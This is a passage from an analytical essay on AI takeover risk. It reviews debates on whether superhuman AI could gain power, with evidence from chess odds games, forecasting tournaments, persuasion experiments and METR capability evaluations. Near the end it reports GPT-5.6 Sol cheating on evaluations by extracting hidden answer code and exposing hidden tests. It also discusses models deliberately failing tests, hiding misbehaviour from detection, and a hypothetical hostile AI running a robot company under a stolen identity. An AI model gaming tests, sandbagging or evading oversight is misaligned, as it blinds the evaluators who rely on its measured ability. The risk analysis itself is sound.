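Removing a premise makes an argument more secure only if the remaining premises still support the conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will plan much better than people and, if it does, a 20% chance that it can also build nanotechnology. A scenario that needs both has at most a 10% chance, while one that needs only the better planning has at most a 50% chance. But the AI might be much less likely to succeed without nanotechnology. Ricón accepts that his version covers fewer dangers, and he recommends it partly because more people will take it seriously.

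Ricón's premises are also less modest than they look. Google has more than 100,000 employees, and at 100 times normal speed they would do at least 10 million years' worth of thinking every year. That is about as much as Karnofsky's population would do after the correction for memory. Ricón doesn't assume that AI can have ideas beyond human understanding, but his AI still does an enormous amount of work. He also assumes that someone has given it the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable and that every safeguard has failed. He therefore describes what a hostile AI could do without estimating how likely one is.

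In the possible attacks Ricón describes, most of the difficulty comes from the physical world. In one, an AI uses a stolen identity to set up a company that builds robots, hires someone to represent it in person, and invents extra employees so that the real ones don't wonder how so few people achieve so much. He doubts that anyone could design good robots without a lot of trial and error, and he expects an employee to notice eventually that the factory is running itself.

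Ricón concludes that the outcome of a conflict with AI depends on the AI's surroundings as well as its abilities. A data centre sent back to 17th-century London could do very little, while one connected to today's internet could do a great deal. He therefore wants people to spend more on cybersecurity and protection against pandemics, and thinks this may be easier than making AI safe. Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed a draft, compared this to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller barriers along the motorway. The comparison is fair if engineers can make the cars safe. But Ricón's measures would be useful even if no AI ever turned hostile, because they would also help against human criminals.

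### Limited services and dangerous knowledge

Ricón thinks progress is more likely to come from many specialised systems than from one general agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, had argued for this view in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler expects AI developers to produce services that each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Developing new services would be another such task. Together, these services might be able to do anything a superintelligence could, although no single system would have long-term goals.

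If Drexler is right, the basic risk argument fails at its second step, the claim that superhuman AI will be goal-directed. His model doesn't require any limit on how good AI services become. The usual objection is that people will connect these services into agents, because an agent that runs a whole project saves its owner the trouble of deciding what to do next. Drexler shows that very capable AI doesn't have to be an agent, but companies may build agents anyway.

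Limited services could also be dangerous without becoming agents. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in 2025 that the deeper problem is the power that comes from understanding nature. An AI that greatly speeds up science may discover cheap and simple ways of causing mass death. Once such a method exists, an AI that obeys its user could be as dangerous as one that has escaped control. Making AI more obedient doesn't solve this problem and could worsen it by making AI more useful to everyone.

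Nielsen's argument requires AI to be very good at science, but not to be able to outwit humanity. The danger grows with the number of people who have access to a method of causing catastrophe. If a million people could learn the method, and each had an independent chance of one in 10 million of using it in a given year, the chance that somebody would use it that year would be nearly 10%.

The evidence from biology is mixed. Ricón describes how researchers recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't infect people, for about $100,000, partly to end a debate about whether it was possible. He notes that terrorists might already be able to make a dangerous virus but haven't done so. One reason may be that laboratory work takes practical skill as well as information. Nielsen's worry therefore applies most to discoveries that take little skill to use, and nobody knows how many of those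 there are.

### Why a little more intelligence may not be enough

The best-known case against these more modest arguments is *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who thinks the risk is a reasonable concern. Grace considers AI that is only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, lists gaps in the argument, and describes what the world might look like if each gap turned out to matter.

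She argues that people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and work together. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of other people have discovered and built. An AI slightly cleverer than any human should therefore be compared with one very clever person rather than with a whole society.

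Grace applies this to weapons. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. She says that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself is wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

Karnofsky's argument about copies directly answers Grace's objection, and Grace allows for this answer. She says that whether AI could take over probably depends on how much thinking all the AI systems do in total, how much of it serves their own goals, and how much of that they spend on gaining power. The Manhattan Project used about 400,000 years of human work, assuming it took four years. A thousand human-level copies would need 400 years to do as much, while 10 million could do it in about two weeks. They would still have to wait for factories and experiments, so a real project would take much longer.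 But whether Grace's objection holds depends on how many copies could run, and estimates of that number differ by a factor of hundreds depending on how one counts memory.

Even a large population of AI systems might gain little power for itself. Grace expects most AI systems to sell their work, as people do, but their owners to receive the money. AI systems may not be able to own property or vote, and employers may prefer people or simpler programs because they can't tell what an AI's goals are. The people competing with AI systems will also have AI tools. An AI that makes pictures would have been far faster than any artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022.

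Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but far from domination. A defender of the risk argument could say that humans are too similar in intelligence for this comparison to mean much, as Yudkowsky did when he placed the village idiot close to Einstein on a scale of intelligence. Grace replies that the range of human skill is often wide. In chess, for example, computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the level of the world champion until 1997.

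Finally, she points out that much of the risk argument also applies to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from those of society, they can do far more than any individual, and they seek power. They cause serious harm, but few people expect them to end humanity. If the difference is that corporations consist of people or aren't intelligent enough, the risk argument needs to include that as a premise.

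### The main replies to Grace

Defenders of the risk argument answer the point about corporations by saying that a company can't keep growing more capable the way AI can. A company employs a small share of humanity, and its staff have to spend much of their time coordinating. This real difference supports Grace's request that the argument mention it.

They also reply, more generally, that she has chosen too low a level of ability. They argue that people will keep building more capable AI because some goals are very hard to achieve and competition keeps making goals harder. For example, a political party whose opponent uses AI to write advertisements needs better AI to win the same election. On this view, some system will eventually be capable enough to take over, even if the first slightly superhuman ones are not.

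This reply relies on a forecast that AI will keep improving until it passes whatever level is dangerous. That is close to the arbitrary-intelligence premise, and it doesn't show that modestly superhuman AI is dangerous. The reply may still be right, but the dangerous level can also rise. A modern soldier could defeat far more ancient warriors than an ancient soldier could, but couldn't conquer a modern country alone, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Similarly, people might use trustworthy AI to control other AI, but only if they have it in time, so slow improvement in AI is much less dangerous than sudden improvement.

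Another reply is that people might find it harder and harder to get what they want, even if AI systems obey the law and leave people as the legal owners of the economy. This could happen without a takeover or a single very capable system. Grace's points about wages and property rights are weaker against this possibility, because an AI can influence a decision without being paid for it. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why people wouldn't notice and change course. The change might also improve people's lives for a while, since many people already live better in economies they don't control than their ancestors did in simpler ones.

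### Playing chess without a rook

Chess offers a rough measure of whether skill can make up for a lack of resources, which is hard to test in politics or war. A strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without one or more pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, played the program Stockfish at various odds. titotal won about 2% of the games when Stockfish started without a rook, half when it lacked both bishops, and 90% when it lacked its queen.

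Stockfish isn't designed for these games and plays as if its opponent will find the best replies. Programmers have since adapted another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against people. The adapted version complicates the position and waits for mistakes. Two Leela Chess Zero articles by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), give results against strong players. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess.

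| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
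| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Leela won 14–2 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Leela lost 20–14 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Drawn match |

These results suggest that a large material advantage is not automatically safe. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90%. Xiong was the only one of more than a dozen strong players to win the queen-for-knight challenge.

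But the right advantage can offset even very great skill. Leela is far better than any human at ordinary chess, but Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, could score evenly against it in slow games if Leela started without a rook. If Leela started without a knight instead, the player would need a rating of about 2600. A program only slightly better than the world champion would almost certainly lose to the champion if it gave up a rook. Chess therefore supports Grace when the difference in skill is modest, and supports her critics more as the difference grows.

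Time matters as much as material. Comparing the two sets of rook games, Kaufman finds that people play about 600 rating points better in slow games than in blitz. Moving first also helps. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman reports that at queen odds a person needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even when Leela moved first, but only 2607 when the person did. If the same is true outside chess, people who could slow down a conflict with AI, or act first, would gain a good deal.

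There are several reasons to doubt how far the chess analogy holds. Nobody knows what in the real world corresponds to a rook, so we can't infer from the results how much money or how many weapons people would need against a hostile AI. In chess both sides see the whole board and know they are playing, while a hostile AI could conceal its plans or win over some of its opponents. People also have options that chess players lack, such as cutting off the AI's power. Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games by December 2025, and an AI couldn't get that much practice at taking over the world.

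A draw may also be worth more in a conflict with AI than in these chess games, because people might only need to avoid losing. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to draw by repeating moves, but they needed wins to claim the prize. The players in Jerusalem won only five of their 31 rook games but avoided defeat in 13, or 42%.

Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day and came out ahead only after more practice. People couldn't try again after an AI had permanently taken control, but they can learn from less capable systems that cause trouble and fail. The AI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were fallible, and people who prepare only for a flawless adversary can miss the harm that fallible ones do.

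## Two predictions that AI cannot far exceed people at forecasting and persuasion

Chess may be a poor guide to contests in which chance matters more and people can use tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give a misleading idea of how far AI could outperform people elsewhere. They predict that AI will not greatly outperform people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities would help an AI gain power, and researchers have since measured similar abilities.

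### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments about AI should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on intelligence. They doubt that anyone can place mice, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so it adds to the power of the people who use it.

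Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which grants much of the arbitrary-intelligence premise, but they deny that capability has to turn into power. They say people who worry about superintelligence have mostly given up on keeping a very capable AI from gaining power, and so try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns. They say this is much easier if AI isn't meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

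Their two predictions are therefore important to their case:

- **Forecasting.** AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They have in mind particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
- **Persuasion.** They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

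They accept that AI will far outperform people at a few real-world tasks, as it has in chess. They think people's main limitation is slowness, which rarely matters outside games. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and stay in control of the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the predictions are hard to make precise. They don't know how much to allow for minor human failings, such as a forecaster's overconfidence or a persuader's limited patience, and they don't define "meaningfully".

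### Why forecasting errors have a minimum

Their reason is irreducible error, the error that remains because the events themselves are partly random. They think this error is high in forecasting and persuasion, and that people are already close to the limit it sets.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how such a limit works. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the square of the difference between that number and the forecast probability, so lower is better. If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

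E = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can reduce (p − q)² to zero by giving the right probability, but cannot reduce q(1 − q). If q is 0.7, the best possible expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Somebody who knows nothing and says 50% can expect 0.25, and a good human forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22. An AI that knows the exact probability improves on the good forecaster's score by only 0.01, or less than 5%, however intelligent it is.

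A small improvement in the score may still be valuable. Suppose a betting market sells a contract for 60p that pays £1 if the event happens. A trader who knows the true probability is 70% makes an average profit of 10p per contract, a return of about 17%. Whether the AI in this example "meaningfully" outperforms the human depends on what the forecast is for.

The minimum also depends on what information a forecaster can get. Suppose many events each seem to a human to have a 70% chance. An AI with better information finds that half of them have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance. Its expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. This is lower than 0.21, the minimum for a human without that information.

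So Narayanan and Kapoor need to be right that political events are largely random, even to someone with all the information anyone could obtain, and that good human forecasters already use most of that information. We can't tell from the formula whether either claim is true, but tournaments between people and AI provide some evidence.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting competitions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. It is therefore possible to forecast much better than the typical person does, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about how far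 AI can surpass the best human forecasters.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run perhaps the closest test. It holds tournaments for bots, most of them built on large language models. Ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their answers from the bots. In the first third of 2026, 173 bots took part. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on questions the Pros hadn't answered, and compared the result with the Pros' combined forecast on 99 shared questions. He chose the bots by their performance on other questions so that he couldn't pick ones that were merely lucky on these 99.

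On Metaculus's scale, 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, both clear wins for the Pros. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). In summer 2026 they scored −0.26, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Neither 2026 difference is statistically significant.

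The best human forecasters still had an edge individually. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

This comparison suits the prediction fairly well, since it sets AI against a team of trained people. But the questions went well beyond geopolitics, including how many cars Tesla would deliver. In spring the bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical questions, though Wilson warns that these samples are small.

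If AI were slightly better than the Pros, even a tournament of 99 questions could easily fail to show it. In the earlier example, one forecaster says 60% and the other says 70% about events whose true probability is 70%. Over 99 independent events, the worse forecaster would come out ahead about one time in seven. It would take roughly 340 events for the better forecaster's average lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance.

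On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Over about four months, hundreds of people and bots had forecast such things as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Even if people and bots were equally good, a bot would win some seasons.

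Other evidence also suggests rough equality. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdraws his view of a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks the two are close, though he works with Preseen, a company that develops AI forecasters. He cites the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own test, ForecastBench. Lightning Rod, another company with an interest in the result, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the superforecasters' median still ranked first on that test, with several AI systems too close behind to tell apart. It adds that the human panel last took part in 2024 and answered different questions.

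Claims based on past events deserve more suspicion. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes one in which an AI had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 questions, against 0.0952 for a crowd of people. But the researchers had applied a statistical correction to the AI's probabilities and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the AI scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd. When the events have already happened, the AI may also find the answers in its search results, a problem that live tournaments avoid.

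### Whether parity refutes the forecasting prediction

It doesn't, because a forecaster who equals the best people hasn't meaningfully outperformed them. Scott Alexander reached a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). He usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, and worked on a reply to them discussed below, but he wrote that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. In July, before the AI's victory in the Cup, he thought the best bots were perhaps slightly better in finance and the best people slightly better at everything else.

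Large profits don't prove that AI can far exceed people at forecasting either. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander explains that a bot can search hundreds of markets every week for bad prices, while a person may need hours for each one. The profits show that AI forecasting is useful, but the bot could be making them by checking more markets faster, without being more accurate than a superforecaster on any single question.

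Later results will be more informative. In February Metaculus (2026) reported a projection that AI systems could outperform its Pro forecasters by mid-2027. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear by then and decisive a year later. If AI keeps improving well beyond the best people, the prediction about forecasting is wrong. If it levels off near them, he thinks there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about persuasion and research as well.

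The last inference is doubtful. AI might level off because the remaining error in forecasting is irreducible, but that would be little evidence about research, where the amount of chance may be quite different. It might also level off because the bots rely on much the same news reports as people. Better sources could then lower the limit, as in the example where extra information reduced the best score from 0.21 to 0.17.

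### The persuasion experiments

AI has surpassed people by more at persuasion than at forecasting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to increase their agreement, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

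The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The best online workers came from a tournament of 1,154 people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Increase in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
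|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead over them in the table is based only on conversations in the same experiment. In the main analysis, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

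The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

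In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased average donations by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants who had talked to the AI or a canvasser about donating did not give detectably more of a new £1 bonus than the control group did.

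Caution is also warranted because the participants did not know their persuaders, had volunteered for paid surveys, and communicated only in writing. A trusted friend, or an experienced salesperson speaking face to face, might be much more persuasive than the human persuaders in these experiments.

### Whether opinions and donations count

Neither result meets the persuasion prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing one's mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice. Giving away part of £1 does, but they had already objected to an earlier study that measured whether AI could get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Someone who gives 20p to help children may likewise want to give it.

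A closer test might give participants £10 and ask the AI to talk them into swapping it for £5, with nobody else benefiting. The cases that matter most for AI risk, such as persuading a guard to release an AI or an engineer to hand over a password, are much harder to study, because researchers can't ethically ruin people as a test. Researchers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as against a person's interests, because otherwise a critic can always say that someone who gave in must have wanted to.

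The experiments are stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are near the limit in persuasion and that human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks. But in written argument about politics, experts were not near the limit, and the main reason seems to have been that they were slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the experiments were unfair to people. Their forecasting prediction refers to teams with simple tools, and they say the same of their persuasion prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested people working alone and stopped them from pasting in prepared text. A team of debaters with a library of prepared facts might have matched the AI. The objection is reasonable as long as people prepare the material, but if an AI tool also writes the arguments, the AI is doing the persuading.

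### Whether intelligence matters less over longer periods

The forecasting tournaments covered only a few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement is still better than AI at forecasting over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence gives less of an advantage over longer periods in general.

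Heninger and Johnson argue, in a summary written for AI Impacts, that more intelligence helps over short periods, when planners can predict events in detail. Over longer periods, detailed prediction fails and even the best planners have to rely on rules of thumb, which take less intelligence to use well. A superintelligence running a company might therefore have no advantage over a human chief executive who consults specialised AI tools for short-term tasks.

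As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers, judges, economists and political scientists score higher in cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They interpret this to mean that intelligence matters more in jobs with shorter time horizons.

Heninger and Johnson point out that the same data would appear if chief executives also needed something else, such as charisma. Suppose Anna scores 10 for intelligence and 4 for charisma, while Björn scores 7 and 9. A court that cares only about intelligence would choose Anna as a judge, while a company that adds the two scores would choose Björn as chief executive, by 16 to 14. The chief executive is then less intelligent than the judge, even though an extra point of intelligence counts just as much for the company as for the court. An AI that scored 20 for intelligence and 9 for charisma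 would easily beat both candidates at either job.

They also think that length of time is the wrong measure, because some systems become unpredictable much sooner than others. And they distinguish the ability needed for the best possible performance from the benefit of a little more intelligence. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system, and learning when to apply them, can be very hard even as the extra benefit of each increase in intelligence falls. They conclude that Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect a smaller advantage than one might think, but not a reason to expect almost none.

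Like Grace's figures on IQ and earnings, the Swedish data compare people only with other people, so they can't show what would happen far above the human range.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project. The project is a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who argued with titotal about nanotechnology. Its members expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and think the resulting systems will be so capable that calculations about what AI can't do will become irrelevant.

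This response doesn't adequately address irreducible error. A more capable AI may find information that nobody has used before, but it can't remove the error that would remain even with all obtainable information. The AI Futures Project accepts that some domains have such limits, and argues more convincingly that there is no reason to expect them to be at the human level.

According to its members, forecasting doesn't really have a "human level". The best forecaster in a city is usually better than the best in a village, the best in the world is better still, and new methods raise the record further. A critic might have placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. The fastest human running speed, 25 miles an hour, likewise isn't a limit on how fast anything can go. Evolution also didn't select people for making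 accurate probabilistic forecasts.

They extend the argument to persuasion, arguing that a person who had never left their village would struggle to imagine a politician as charismatic as Ronald Reagan. They are more cautious about forecasting, where they agree that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example and that there may not be much room for improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains a partial answer. They say human ability grows through better methods and tools, and several of the advances in this history came that way. They compare AI with people who use AI, and don't think it can be more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. If forecasters use the best AI available, new records in AI forecasting will raise human performance too.

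That answer works only while people contribute something. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. Riviere says he treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster whose views help him improve his own. If forecasters eventually do best by copying the AI's answer, they will equal it only because they have stopped making their own judgements. They would then have no independent way to notice if a hostile AI gave them false forecasts.

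Hackenburg and colleagues' results support the AI Futures Project on persuasion, at least in writing and about politics. The AI increased agreement by about 13 points and the best debaters by fewer than 10, so the debaters had not reached the limit of persuasion. But the results don't rule out a higher limit. Someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points, and the AI's lead over people was smaller among participants who already tended to agree, at 3.7 points instead of 8.7. If the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information, that advantage also depends on how much a person can read in a quarter of an hour.

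An AI that persuades better than every expert might still be unable to talk a careful guard into releasing it. An argument for AI risk that depends on the AI persuading such a guard needs evidence about that specific task.

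## Measured capability as a bound, and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

People with evidence about a particular ability don't have to assume it is unlimited. They can specify the level of ability at which a safeguard would fail, measure how capable the AI is, and leave a margin between the two for measurement error and further progress. Yudkowsky warns against relying on such estimates in his omnipotence test, but people with access to the AI can check them.

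METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reasoned this way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It had already judged that models modestly better than OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to pose a danger by automating AI research or by copying themselves and escaping control. The new model's result was on trend, so METR counted it as one of those models.

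### How METR estimates a time horizon

The figure of 2 hours 42 minutes is a 50% time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs, however long the AI spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates instead.
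2. The AI attempts each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for attempts in which the AI cheated, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

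p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time at four-hour tasks. Those values roughly fit Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in early 2026.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and does not measure reliability. On the curve above, the AI would reach 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes or less. The objection is serious if the question is whether AI can replace a programmer.

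An attacker can often tolerate failed attempts, so the low-success end of the curve matters more for arguments about risk. The curve gives a 9% chance of success at a task that takes a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 61%. Real attempts are less independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed on another third, so trying again could help only with the rest.

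Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the first criticism. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times know less about each task than people who do that work every day, so they probably take longer. Both features make the AI look more capable than it would be in an ordinary job, but when setting a safety margin, overestimating capability is less dangerous than underestimating it.

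### Three results for one model

In June 2026 the method failed to produce a usable number. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests.

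The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

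To see how a few attempts can matter so much, suppose a test has five very long tasks, and a model solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the three tasks the model cheated on, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only two tasks.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. That figure is sensible for an employer who wants the work done as instructed, but less suitable as a safety bound, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and scoring the attempt as a failure hides that ability. Finding a hidden test is also some evidence of skill at getting round restrictions.

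The 270-hour figure may instead overstate Sol's ability, because copying an answer can be far easier than working it out. It therefore doesn't show that Sol can do nearly seven weeks of a programmer's work.

METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the level OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. Both suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion is a reasonable judgement, but it isn't a measured upper limit. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, though it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

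METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Bostrom's warning that an AI could deliberately fail tests is also relevant, because METR saw Sol reason about its test environment.

### When the tests become too easy

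Cheating made long time horizons even harder to measure, which was already difficult because METR had few very long tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But only five of the 228 took 16 hours or longer, and by May METR had added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

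We can learn very little about a model from five tasks. If it solves three of them, and each counts as one independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to about 95%. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the method of analysis, and notes that no task is longer than 30 hours.

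A test can place an upper limit on an AI's ability only if it includes tasks the AI can't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which left few tasks that could limit the estimate from above. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end of such an interval may be fairly secure, while the upper end, which a safety argument depends on, is mostly extrapolation.

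Forecasts made from these measurements can become outdated quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

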